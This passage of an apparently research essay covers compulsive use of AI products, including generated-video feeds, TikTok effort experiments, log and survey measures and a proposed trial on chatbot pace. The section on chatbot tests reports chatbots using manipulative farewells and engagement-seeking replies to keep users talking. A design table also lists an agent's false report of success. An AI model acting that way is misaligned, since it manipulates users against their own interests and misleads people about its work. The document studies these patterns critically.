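As the feed improves, event frequency falls by about three-quarters while the number of liked clips nearly doubles, so a bored viewer can have a higher event frequency than an absorbed one. Slot machines differ in this respect, because the reels do not slow down when the game is better.

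The second loop is making images and videos. According to the help pages of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, a user of its apps types a prompt, gets several images and chooses one to animate. Meta says the user can then change a detail and regenerate the video. If each attempt takes a minute to request, wait for and judge, the user gets 60 results an hour, about the pace of live roulette. Posting adds a slower reward, because Meta makes posts public and lets other people remix them.

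A prompt often produces something close to, but not exactly, what the user had in mind. In Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids*, the neuroscientist and psychiatrist Jonathan Morrow calls a similar pattern "teasing". He says apps work out what people want, show them something close to it, and a few clicks later show them something closer. An image generator can have the same effect without anyone intending it. A new attempt may fix the hands but spoil the face, which gives the user a reason to try again.

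### Sora, Vibes and Pocket

OpenAI launched Sora, a social app for generated video, on September 30, 2025, along with its Sora 2 model (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that goes to short video. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, shut down the app and website on April 26, and scheduled outside developers' access to end on September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

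Sora used a lot of computing power when AI companies were short of it, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports. Its popularity was also fading, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on a possible return. According to the summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, the plan was to hand the model to a start-up co-founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles, but the two sides had not agreed terms. The start-up would sell tools to film-makers, so the plan would not bring back the feed.

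Meta's feed, Vibes, has lasted longer. Meta announced it in September 2025 as part of the Meta AI app (*Introducing Vibes*, 2025) and extended it to Europe that November (*Bringing Vibes to Europe*, 2025). By February 2026, Meta was testing a separate Vibes app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). The first version was available in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today. In July 2026, Meta's help page *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* still gave instructions for both the Meta AI and Vibes apps.

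Meta has since applied the format to games. In its Pocket app, people can describe a small game for AI to build and browse a feed of games that others have made (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). Pocket became available across the United States in August 2026, and Gizmo, the app it came from, closed the same day (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*). Generated clips are also moving into ordinary social media. Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now* describes a November 2026 feature that turns a user's avatar into a dancing video and is due to reach Instagram Stories.

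Sora had a fast, endless feed like TikTok's but was short-lived, losing popularity within six months. This is evidence against the idea that such a feed is enough to hook people, but it is weak. A product can lose most of its audience while a few people use it compulsively, and many people may have preferred videos of real events.

### What generation could add to a feed

The most obvious thing generation adds to a feed is an unlimited supply, but this changes little for most viewers because TikTok and YouTube already have far more clips than anyone could watch. Schüll, the anthropologist who described the "machine zone", lists "bottomlessness" among the features that ordinary feeds share with slot machines. Generation would matter most for people with narrow tastes. Someone who likes only videos of miniature steam trains in the snow may run out of filmed ones, and generated videos would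 remove that stopping cue.

AI could also generate clips for a single viewer, but Vibes does this only when the user asks. Its feed shows clips that other users made and posted, as Sora's did. Meta said at the launch that the selection would become more personalised over time, as in ordinary recommendation. The tools for making clips are more personal. Users can put themselves into a picture, or their friends if the friends' settings allow it, and Meta's image model draws on Instagram for social context, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*.

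The most novel possibility is rapid adjustment, in which the product would generate each clip based on how the viewer reacted to the last one. A recommendation system can only choose among existing clips, whereas a generator could remake a funny dog video with the same dog, different music and an earlier punchline. Vibes and Pocket let users request such changes, but each request takes effort and a wait. A feed that made them automatically would give viewers similarly personalized clips without the effort or the wait.

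Cost is one obstacle to generating a separate feed for each viewer. An hour of viewing takes 360 ten-second clips. At an assumed one cent per clip, that hour would cost $3.60 to generate for a single viewer, but about a third of a cent per viewer if a thousand people watched the same clips. The thousandfold difference does not depend on the assumed price, and it favours shared feeds until generation becomes very cheap.

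It is also unclear whether a perfectly adjusted feed would be more compulsive. In the simple model of learning from surprise, a feed in which every clip is equally good produces no lasting prediction errors. A company that wanted to exploit unpredictability would have to mix in worse clips. But if people overuse feeds because they enjoy them or want to escape from something, better clips would increase overuse.

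### Working for TikTok

In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues report the most direct test of whether short video resembles an addictive drug. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then ran two experiments that measured how much effort people would make to get TikTok, rather than asking how much they wanted it.

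The task required effort in the form of mouse clicks. After measuring each person's top clicking speed, the researchers offered a series of challenges. The easiest required clicking at 30% of that speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest required 90% for 17 seconds. Success earned between two and five points. Anyone who declined a challenge waited for the same length of time and got one point. Participants believed that more points would give them more time on TikTok and less time reading magazines in a break after the task, but everyone got the same amount.

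The researchers then fitted a model of each person's choices:

chance of accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + V)), where V = a × reward − b × effort².

Here a and b describe how strongly the person responds to points and to effort. The researchers measured wanting with α, the person's general readiness to accept offers regardless of the points or effort involved. When V is zero, a person with an α of 0 accepts half of the offers, and a person with an α of 1 accepts 73%. To measure liking, the researchers asked participants during the break to rate how pleasant they were finding the app.

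The first experiment compared TikTok with Netflix. Ninety-five people aged 18 to 27 came to two sessions about a week apart. They worked for time on TikTok in one session, using their own phones and accounts, and for time on Netflix in the other, where they had to pick one title and stay with it. The breaks lasted ten minutes.

The second experiment took place online with 235 people aged 18 to 35, of whom 122 had agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" and 113 had disagreed. Everyone briefly tried ordinary TikTok and a silent, greyscale version, then worked once for each.

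| Prediction from addiction theory | Result |
|---|---|
| People want TikTok more than Netflix | No clear difference: 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval −0.10 to 0.28) |
| The gap between wanting and liking is larger for TikTok than for Netflix | Yes, by 0.37 standard deviations (0.17 to 0.59), because people liked TikTok less |
| That gap is larger in people who feel addicted | No difference found |
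| People who feel addicted keep working when TikTok gets worse | No, and they may have cut back more than the others |

The second result looks like the gap between wanting and liking that incentive-sensitisation theory predicts, but the theory attributes that gap to growing wanting, whereas here people worked about as hard for TikTok as for Netflix and enjoyed it less. Scores on the most widely used questionnaire about social media addiction were not related to wanting, to the gap between wanting and liking, or to the response to the grey version.

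People who felt addicted, however, liked ordinary TikTok more than the others, by 0.41 standard deviations, and removing the colour and sound reduced their enjoyment more. Gunschera and colleagues suggest that such people may be unusually sensitive to what the app offers. This is almost the opposite of the pattern in drug users who still crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

These results count against the strong claim that TikTok's design gives it a drug-like motivational pull, far beyond that of other entertainment. They are also indirect evidence about event frequency. A Netflix viewer in the experiment watched one title for ten minutes, while a TikTok viewer could get through dozens of clips. If rapid, unpredictable clips greatly increased wanting, the experiment should have shown some sign of it. But the two products differ in many ways besides speed, and wanting could be high for both,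 since Netflix also tries to keep people watching.

The evidence on people who felt addicted is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The data on their wanting were only about 1.5 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. The estimated difference was 0.16 standard deviations, apparently towards more wanting among those who felt addicted, judging by the signs of the other group comparisons. A difference of 0.4 would still fit the data.

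### Whether the task resembles scrolling

The grey version of TikTok reduced liking by almost a full standard deviation, yet people in general were as ready to work for it as for ordinary TikTok. This may reflect a flaw in the measure. It seems more likely that α does not respond much to the quality of the reward than that wanting had become separate from liking in everybody, including those who said they were not addicted. If α can't distinguish good TikTok from bad TikTok, its failure to distinguish TikTok from Netflix is less informative.

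Several things could explain this. A person who refused a challenge had to sit idle for up to 17 seconds, so clicking may have been the less boring choice. People may also have wanted the points themselves, as they do in games. They accepted more challenges when more points were available, so they cared about points, but they may not have cared what the points would buy. A few extra minutes of TikTok may also be worth little to someone who can use it freely an hour later.

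Scrolling at home also takes almost no effort. People who say they can't control their use rarely describe working hard to reach the app. They open it without thinking and then fail to close it. Gunschera and colleagues measured how willing people were to work for access, but did not give them an open-ended session to end themselves. They also did not test responses to reminders of the app or the ability to hold back, which they acknowledge could lead to problematic use.

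A useful follow-up would reverse the clicking task by offering people who are already scrolling a rising sum of money to stop, while varying how quickly the next clip appears. If people demanded more money to leave a faster feed but did not enjoy it more, that would support the gambling comparison in a way the clicking task could not.

### Likes and posting

Research on reward learning in social media mostly concerns people who post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. People posted sooner when likes were arriving at a higher rate, a pattern that fitted a model of animals working for food.

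A simple version of the trade-off shows why. Posting in a hurry takes effort, which can be written as C ÷ t for a gap of t between posts. Waiting costs R × t in missed likes, where R is the usual rate of likes. The total, C ÷ t + R × t, is smallest when

t = √(C ÷ R).

If likes become four times as frequent, the best gap between posts is half as long. In an online experiment that accompanied the analysis, 176 people used an imitation social media site, and those who got more likes posted sooner. More likes therefore cause people to post sooner, at least over a short session.

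Later work adds some qualifications. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues (2024), in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, found that likes affected young people's posting on Instagram more strongly than adults'. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, found that likes had little influence on people with a strong habit of posting. If these findings hold, reward may help to establish the habit of posting, which then depends less on reward.

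These findings apply more readily to making clips than to watching them. A person who posts on Vibes might make more clips if earlier ones attract likes or remixes. But posts are often days apart and likes arrive over hours, so the research demonstrates reward learning at a low event frequency. It doesn't show that swiping through a feed works the same way. Responding to rewards is also normal and isn't in itself compulsive, as when a baker makes more of the loaves that sell.

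### Removing autoplay and adding friction

Schüll argues that people find it harder to leave an app when they can scroll faster. She bases this partly on gambling industry research that, by her account, found people gambled longer when play on video slots was faster. Most published experiments on slot machines did not find this, so the claim about feeds needs evidence from studies of feeds.

The closest experiments changed the pauses between videos. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) had some of 76 American Netflix users turn autoplay off. Those users watched less per day and in shorter sessions. Autoplay seems to increase viewing, but turning it off lengthens the gap between episodes and also requires a decision to continue, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The experiment on auto-play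 at a Swedish casino had the same ambiguity. Netflix episodes are long enough that a few extra seconds between them hardly change the number per hour, which suggests that the decision matters more than the speed.

Other researchers have studied an obstacle that comes before the feed. Grüning and colleagues (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, studied an app that makes people wait briefly when they try to open another app they have selected, then offers them the option of turning back. Over six weeks, 280 users turned back 36% of the time, and by the end they tried to open the selected apps 37% less often than in the first week. These people had installed the tool because they wanted to cut down, and the field study had no comparison group.

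A separate experiment with 500 people tested the parts of the interruption. The option to turn back had the largest effect and the delay also helped, but a message asking people to reflect did not. These findings are more encouraging for stopping cues than those on the pop-up messages that gamblers mostly ignored. However, turning back before opening a feed may be much easier than leaving one halfway through, and people could view less without feeling less compelled to view.

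### Time as the stake

Viewers can lose time to a feed even when they have no money at stake. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive scrolled for three hours one Saturday while researching TikTok for Sora, and later deleted the app. According to the headline, OpenAI closed Sora for the same reason, but Constantin reports that it did so because of Sora's use of computing power. If Altman stayed off TikTok after deleting it, that would also be a sign of control.

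Watching clips for half an hour in a waiting room may be harmless, but losing half an hour of sleep to them every night can do real damage. A casino can record how much a gambler has lost, but a company can't determine from its app's logs whether a user would otherwise have been asleep.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimates how much of people's app use is unwanted by their own standards. In an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, some received an optional tool for limiting their future use, and it reduced their time on the apps studied by about 16%. People who are happy with their habits have no reason to set limits, so this suggests that some of the participants' use went against their own wishes. The effects of temporary payments for using the apps less also outlasted the payments, which is a sign of habit. The paper's economic model attributes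 31% of social media use to self-control problems, which would be about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours a day on these apps.

This is good evidence that lost time can be a real loss, but it does not affect viewers in every way that lost money affects gamblers. A gambler who is £200 down can hope to win it back with the next bet, whereas a viewer cannot get a wasted evening back. The viewer might keep watching in the hope of finding one video that makes the evening worthwhile, but that hope is vaguer, with no set amount to recover.

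Losing time also differs from losing money. A gambler can see their balance, and if it reaches zero they have to pause unless they find more money. A viewer sees no such balance and can keep watching by sleeping less. But a gambler can lose a month's wages in an evening, and a viewer can't lose a month of time that quickly. The harm from a feed has to build up over repeated sessions, so one long session is weaker evidence of harm than one large gambling loss.

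Making clips can involve money as well as time. OpenAI sold credits that people could use for Sora, and after the closure it let them spend the remainder on its coding tool. When each attempt has a price,

average cost of a satisfactory clip = price per attempt ÷ chance of success.

If an attempt costs 50 cents and one in eight turns out well, a good clip costs $4 on average, and an unlucky user will pay much more. Users who pay per attempt buy an uncertain result, see it within a minute or so and can immediately buy another. This is closer to playing a slot machine than anything in the free feed is. But there is no cash prize, so another attempt can produce a better clip but can't win back the money spent on earlier ones.

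## How to test an AI product for compulsive use

Usage logs do not show whether people are using a product against their own wishes, so a test for compulsive use also needs users' reports. To find out whether speed contributes, researchers have to change the speed and keep the rest of the product the same.

### Measurements from logs

The inter-event interval is the most direct measure of pace, but its average can hide bursts of rapid use. Suppose one user regenerates a reply 50 times at five-second intervals and then sends 10 messages three minutes apart, while another sends 60 messages, one every 34 seconds. Both have an average interval of about 34 seconds, since (50 × 5 + 10 × 180) ÷ 60 ≈ 34, but only the first user reaches the pace of a slot machine. A test should report the whole distribution, or at least the share of intervals below a limit such as 10 seconds.

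Reward variability is harder to measure because it requires ratings of a sample of replies or some other record of reward. The amount of variation is also not enough, because a product that alternates good and bad replies varies as much as one that mixes them at random, yet users can learn the first pattern. Flayelle, Brevers and colleagues (2023), in *A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours*, emphasise uncertainty that experience cannot reduce. A measure of it could compare each rating with the best prediction from the user's earlier ratings:

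unpredictability = average of (actual rating − predicted rating)².

If a good reply scores 1 and a bad one 0, unpredictability is 0 when good and bad replies strictly alternate and the user has learned the pattern. It is 0.25 when each reply is randomly good or bad with equal probability, because the best prediction is always 0.5.

The table lists these and three other log measures. Each has an innocent explanation.

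| Log measure | Possible sign of compulsive use | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-event intervals | Long runs of very short intervals | The user is looking for one good result |
| Reward variability | Many repeated attempts with unpredictable results | The task is difficult |
| Session length | Sessions keep getting longer | The user has found more uses for the product |
| Returns after an attempted exit | The user says goodbye or closes the app, then comes back within minutes | The user remembered another question |
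| Use at night | Use spreads into the person's usual sleeping hours | Shift work, travel or a new baby |

Session length also depends on how long a gap has to be before it ends a session. Someone who sends a message every 25 minutes for ten hours has one ten-hour session if the limit is 30 minutes, but about two dozen single-message sessions if the limit is 20 minutes.

### Measurements from users

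An app could ask people at the start of a session how long they plan to stay, then compare the answer with the logged length of the session. The question might itself act as a stopping cue, so the app should ask it in only some sessions, chosen at random. If those sessions are shorter on average than the others, the difference is the effect of asking.

Failed attempts to cut down are easiest to observe when users can set their own limits, because the log then records each override. A single override to finish a task means little, but someone who sets the same limit every morning and overrides it every night is much closer to compulsive use. Many people never set a limit, so researchers would also need to ask everyone whether they had tried to cut down and how it went.

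To separate wanting from liking, the app could ask users how much they want to use it before they start and how pleasant it was afterwards. Flayelle and colleagues warn that questions about craving often use general words such as "urge" or "desire", which may mean different things for different activities. Tracking changes in one person's answers is therefore safer than comparing a chatbot's score with a slot machine's.

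Flayelle and colleagues describe gaming disorder as the only online behaviour besides gambling that the World Health Organization's classification of diseases recognises as an addictive disorder. A diagnosis requires distress or substantial impairment, meaning damage to things like sleep, work and relationships. The other criteria are impaired control, giving gaming increasing priority over other activities, and continuing despite negative consequences. The same standard would help separate compulsive users of AI products from enthusiasts.

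### Why logs alone cannot identify compulsive users

Suppose that 300 of a product's 10,000 users use it compulsively, and the company flags the 1,000 people with the most hours. Even if compulsive users are four times as likely as the average user to be in that group, the company flags only 120 of them and misses 180. The other 880 people it flags are not compulsive users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges a similar problem in detecting distress. When a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

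Hours of use also seem to be a poor guide with chatbots, as they are with social media. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examined about 2,000 Claude users and found that their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The link could run in either direction, since unhappy people may use a chatbot less deliberately.

Combining several log measures would help, but it could still flag people whose use isn't compulsive. A nurse who works nights and is using a chatbot to plan a wedding, for example, could have long sessions, late hours and quick returns after saying goodbye. Logs are more useful for choosing which users to ask about their use. They can also show a change in one person's habits, which is more informative than a comparison with other users.

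### Tests of what chatbots say

Most existing evaluations examine the content of replies. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behaviour, includes a category for replies that encourage the user to keep talking beyond what is needed to answer or clarify the question. Others cover flattering agreement, making the chatbot seem more human, and presenting it as better than human company. The benchmark also identifies replies that maintain boundaries, for example by suggesting that the user talk to a person.

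Counting engagement-seeking replies does not show how well they work. In the study of farewells by De Freitas and colleagues, complaints that the user was leaving too soon were the most common tactic, at 34.2% of manipulative replies. Hints about something the user would miss made up 15.5%, but in the accompanying experiment they kept people chatting far longer than complaints did. An app that replaced its complaints with half as many hints would score better on a count and probably be harder to leave.

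OpenAI tests its models for emotional reliance. It worries about users who seem exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week, so the same rate would mean at least 1.5 million people. The estimate is rough because such conversations are hard to detect. Even clinicians who rated replies about emotional reliance and other mental health topics agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

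More recent tests use simulated users who react to what the model says over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on two models, gives the share of messages that complied with company policy in deliberately difficult conversations. On emotional reliance, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considered the two largely comparable, and saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users.

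A test that scores a chatbot by the proportion of its replies that are acceptable cannot show that a user is sending too many messages. A chatbot that sends someone 20 acceptable replies scores 100%, and so does one that keeps the same person up all night with 400.

An acceptable reply can also invite another message. In one of OpenAI's examples of good behaviour, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and ChatGPT encourages them to value other people, then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. The technology newsletter Platformer objected that this question asks the user for a compliment, which is an odd way to discourage dependence. A test for emotional reliance and a test for engagement-seeking could reasonably give this reply different scores.

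### Why these tests cannot detect an effect of pacing

A test that scores only the text of replies does not measure the pace of the exchange. It will give the same score to a product that delivers a message after two seconds and one that delivers the same message after a minute. It will also miss the interval before the user writes again.

Simulated conversations, even longer ones, can't show whether fast replies keep people awake. A simulated user doesn't sleep, and waits affect it only if its designers decide how it should respond to them, so the results would only reflect the designers' assumptions. Simulation is a good way to look for dangerous advice that emerges gradually. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation that simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models.

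A test that sends messages directly to the model also misses the app's notifications, autoplay and buttons for regenerating replies. Three AI companies gave Transluce special access to study how the consumer apps differ from the direct connections that most evaluators use. Testing the app can reveal other failures too. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alerts arrived.

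Pace is harder to define for voice products. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes voice models that can listen and respond continuously, without waiting for a clear end to the user's turn. Researchers might have to measure pauses and overlapping speech instead, because there are no separate turns to count.

### Checklists of design features

Another approach is to look for features that might weaken users' control. Flayelle and colleagues reviewed research on games, gambling, pornography, shopping, social networks and streaming, and sorted these features into six categories. The first two, reward schedules and personalised triggers, work mainly through habits and learned responses. The other four affect how people weigh the costs and benefits of continuing. The table adds AI examples to their taxonomy.

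| Category | Gambling example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward schedules | Random payouts | A button that regenerates a reply |
| Personalised triggers | Push notifications | An unsolicited message from a companion |
| Overvalued outcomes | Free bets and improved odds | Constant praise for a lonely user |
| Interference with deliberation | Offers to cash out a bet early | An offer to lift a usage limit in the middle of a task |
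| Partly fulfilled goals | Bets that follow one another | A roleplay scene that ends on a cliffhanger |
| Encouragement of mistaken beliefs | Near misses | An agent's false report of success |

Event frequency fits best under interference with deliberation, the category where Flayelle and colleagues put autoplay, because a fast product leaves users less time to consider the consequences.

The taxonomy can help testers decide what to test, but finding a feature in a product does not show that it causes harm. Much of the underlying research on games has the same weakness as the gambling surveys, because it compares players at a single point in time. Flayelle and colleagues also knew of no formal analysis of reward schedules in products other than gambling. *Defining, Classifying and Identifying Addictive Patterns in Digital Products* (Beltrán, 2025) offers another taxonomy, with guidelines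 for spotting addictive patterns in user interfaces. Even if two inspectors using the same checklist agree on what an app contains, their agreement does not show whether users struggle to close it.

### An experiment on speed and unpredictability

A factorial experiment that varies both pace and reward could test the theory more directly. For example, regular adult users of a companion chatbot could agree to try different versions for several weeks. Researchers would randomly assign each person to a normal or slowed pace, and separately to steady or variable reward, which makes four groups.

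In the normal version, users can send another message as soon as they like. In the slowed version, replies appear just as quickly, but the app then waits 60 seconds before it accepts another message or a request to regenerate the reply. Users can read and type during the wait. Someone who used to send a message every 30 seconds could send fewer than 60 an hour instead of 120, and someone who regenerated replies every five seconds would slow down far more. A much shorter pause might change nothing, because users would spend it reading and typing.

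The reward has to vary without making the answers less useful. The method that Kirk and colleagues used to adjust a chatbot's warmth could do this, since their warm and cold versions were about equally helpful. Every reply would have a warmth setting of 0.25 in the steady groups and a randomly chosen setting of 0 or 0.5 in the variable groups, so the average setting would be the same. A pilot study would have to confirm that people found the two versions equally warm and useful on average. Replies in the steady groups would still vary in content, so the test would compare less variability with more.

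Everyone would use the normal version for two weeks to establish their habits, then their assigned version for eight weeks. Each evening, the app would ask whether they had used the chatbot for longer than they meant to that day. The primary outcome, specified in advance, would be the number of days with a "yes" in the last four of those eight weeks. By then, the novelty of the variable version and some of the irritation with the slow one should have worn off. A final survey four weeks after everyone returned to the normal version would show whether any effect lasted.

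This outcome is a closer measure of compulsive use than hours of use, but it does not measure harm. The secondary outcomes would therefore be failed attempts to cut down, impairment, and how much users want the product compared with how much they like it. Choosing a single primary outcome prevents the researchers from picking whichever result looks most striking. With 12 independent measures and no real effects, they would have a 46% chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95¹²).

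The trial should pay particular attention to people who report, before it starts, that they have tried and failed to cut down their chatbot use. In the slot machine experiments, the hints that speed affected stopping came mainly from people who already had a gambling problem. If people who had failed to cut down their chatbot use made up half the sample, the researchers would have enough of them to analyze separately.

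To protect vulnerable participants, the trial would remove anyone who reported serious harm, such as repeated nights without sleep, and offer them help. Halfway through, an independent committee would compare impairment between the two speeds and between the two kinds of reward. It would stop the trial if either difference had a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 1% of the time. This threshold carries a small risk of stopping the trial because of a chance difference, but waiting for near certainty would leave participants exposed to a harmful version for longer.

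### How many people the trial would need

The required number depends mostly on the smallest effect that the researchers want to detect. Call it d, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% threshold, the number of people needed at each speed is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d².

If d is 0.1, n is 15.68 ÷ 0.01 = 1,568, so the trial needs 3,136 people, or 784 in each of the four groups. The company can use the same people to compare steady and variable reward, which is the main advantage of a factorial design. If a quarter of participants drop out, the company would have to recruit about 4,200.

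Suppose people use the chatbot longer than intended on an average of 6 days out of 28, with a standard deviation of 6 days. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is then 0.6 days. That could mean that everyone is affected slightly, or that one person in ten loses control on 6 more days out of 28. The second would be a serious problem even though the average is the same, so researchers should publish the whole distribution.

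Zack and colleagues proposed that uncertainty and frequency work together. To test this, the researchers would have to find out whether slowing the product has a larger effect when rewards are variable than when they are not. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between those two effects takes about 12,500 people who finish the trial. With a quarter as many, 3,136, the researchers could test each factor separately but would probably miss a modest combined effect.

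The same limit applies to vulnerable users. If they made up half of those who finished, the trial could detect an effect of about 0.14 among them. It could reliably show that they were more affected than everyone else only if the difference was about 0.2 or more.

A large AI company could realistically run a trial of this size. Every participant's answers add information, so the trial can be much smaller than one that counts cases of a disorder, which very few people develop.

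### When a delay makes the product worse

People in the slowed groups may spend less time on the chatbot because the delays irritate them. A drop in use alone would therefore not show that the fast version had weakened their control over how long they spent on it.

If the pause comes after the reply instead of before it, only people who want to continue have to wait. Suppose a reply normally takes three seconds. With a 60-second pause before the reply, a person with one urgent question waits 63 seconds for an answer. With the pause afterwards, they get the answer in three seconds and can leave. The minimum interval between replies is the same either way. A pause after the reply also comes when people could decide to stop, whereas waiting for an uncertain answer gives them a reason to stay.

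A fifth group of 784 people could have the delay before each reply instead of after it, with the same steady warmth as one of the paused groups. If both delays reduced unwanted use equally, the longer interval between replies would be the most likely cause. If only the delay before the reply reduced it, people may have disliked waiting for answers. If only the pause afterwards reduced it, having time to reconsider would be a more plausible cause.

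Even a pause after the reply interrupts a conversation that a user may value, and long pauses seemed to frustrate the slot machine players in the experiment by Harris and colleagues. The trial should therefore ask users how useful and how annoying they find each version. It should also record their use of other chatbots, because people who switch to a faster rival have not gained any control over their use.

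The researchers can also compare planned with unplanned use. In both examples below, the pause reduces total use from 60 minutes a day to 45, but for different reasons.

| Version | Planned minutes | Unplanned minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 | 20 |
| Slowed, if people only like it less | 30 | 15 |
| Slowed, if it helps people stop | 38 | 7 |

If the pause helps people stop, unplanned use should fall by a much larger proportion than planned use, whereas both should fall by roughly the same proportion if people only like the product less. Comparing the two is a better check than adjusting the results for total time, which could remove part of the effect of speed, as adjusting for involvement can in gambling surveys.

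### Access to usage data

AI companies hold most of the data such a trial would need, and only they can change the pace of their products for existing users. OpenAI's trial of GPT-5.6 with real users suggests that a company can already compare versions of a chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and it could test them by randomly varying when they appear. But a company has an interest in the results of a study of its own product, so outside researchers should take part.

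Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of Claude, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only grouped results. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, safety, confidentiality and accuracy but could not block unflattering findings. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

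In the Oxford team's early results, patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment in conversations with Claude closely resembled those in a separate study of ordinary internet browsing. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots absorb people in an unusual way, but it is weak because it relies on Claude's interpretation of what users wrote, and someone desperate to stop may never mention it to the chatbot.

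The pilot's methods would not be enough to study compulsive use. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), each study used its own random sample of conversations, and the system did not support following people over time. Researchers could count the messages in a conversation, but they could not find out whether the same person had returned at 3 a.m. or had been trying to quit for a month. The pilot also left out business customers, so researchers would learn little from it about employees who use coding agents at work.

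The wording of the questions can also produce false positives. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. If researchers asked it "What signs of compulsive use does this user show?", it would therefore report signs in every user. The question needs a "none" option, and researchers should check the answers against what users say about themselves.

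Outside researchers can build their own chat app on a commercial model, which lets them control the pace and record all use, but participants may not care about a new app as much as they do about a companion they have known for a year. Researchers can also ask volunteers to share their chat histories and answer surveys. This shows how people use the real product, but people ashamed of their use may not volunteer.

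A joint trial would combine the advantages of both approaches. The company would change the pace for consenting participants, while an independent team would assign the groups, run the surveys and publish the results. For each participant and day, the team would need the number of messages, the distribution of intervals, the length of sessions and the minutes of use during usual sleeping hours, but not the text of any conversations. These figures are less sensitive than the text, but an unusual daily pattern could still identify someone, so the team would have to analyse them on a secure system.

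## What rules on speed and rewards could achieve

Governments have started to regulate compulsive use without waiting for a trial of this kind. Britain limits the speed of online gambling, and several governments have passed or proposed laws on companion chatbots and addictive social media. The chatbot and social media laws mostly target long sessions, notifications and particular design features, not speed.

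### British limits on online gambling

Britain has required each online slots game to last at least 2.5 seconds since October 2021, and most other casino games at least 5 seconds since January 2025. The Gambling Commission's *RTS 14* requires players to release the button and press it again for each game, so they can't start a series of games by holding it down. It also bans turbo modes and buttons that stop the reels early. The Commission's *RTS 8* bans autoplay by requiring customers to commit to each game individually. Slots must also display the session's length and how much the player has won or lost, as the lawyer Paterson explains in *Gambling Commission Consultation Response on Online Slots Game Design and Reverse Withdrawals*.

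The evidence for some of these rules was thin. Before it banned autoplay on slots, the Gambling Commission surveyed 358 online slots players, 190 of whom had used the feature. Paterson considered this research very limited. Operators argued that autoplay could help people control their spending by letting them choose the number of spins in advance, according to the Commission's *Consultation response*. That is plausible, because a series of 50 spins has a built-in end. However, the later experiment at a Swedish casino suggests that autoplay increases gambling overall.

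The five-second limit was a compromise. Some respondents to the Gambling Commission's consultation wanted 60, 72 or 144 seconds, while others said there was no clear evidence for five. The Commission replied that much slower games would be less enjoyable and might drive people to other kinds of gambling. In its survey of online casino players, at least 70% rated the speed of each of seven game types "just right". But people can be satisfied with a speed that harms them, and the slot machine players studied by Harris and colleagues did not seem to notice that speed made them less careful.

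Casino games already lasted more than five seconds on average, so the five-second minimum affects only the fastest ones. The roulette experiment that reduced gambling allowed one spin every 60 seconds, 12 times as long, so it provides little support for a five-second rule.

The Gambling Commission decided against setting a different speed for each type of game, partly because companies would invent variants that blurred the categories. This problem would be worse with AI, since a single chatbot can be a companion, a coding tool and an image generator within one conversation.

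### The ban on celebrating losses

British rules also forbid online casino games from celebrating a return that is no larger than the stake. *Cue the sad trombone* (Myles, Bennett and Newall, 2026) tested whether slots complied by placing 1,904 bets on 26 popular games at a major British operator in early 2024. Of these bets, 197 returned only part of the stake, almost as many as the 203 that won. After these partial returns, 17 of the 26 games played sounds they also used for wins. Some played part of the winning sequence, such as its final chime, and in several games the sounds for wins and losses were indistinguishable.

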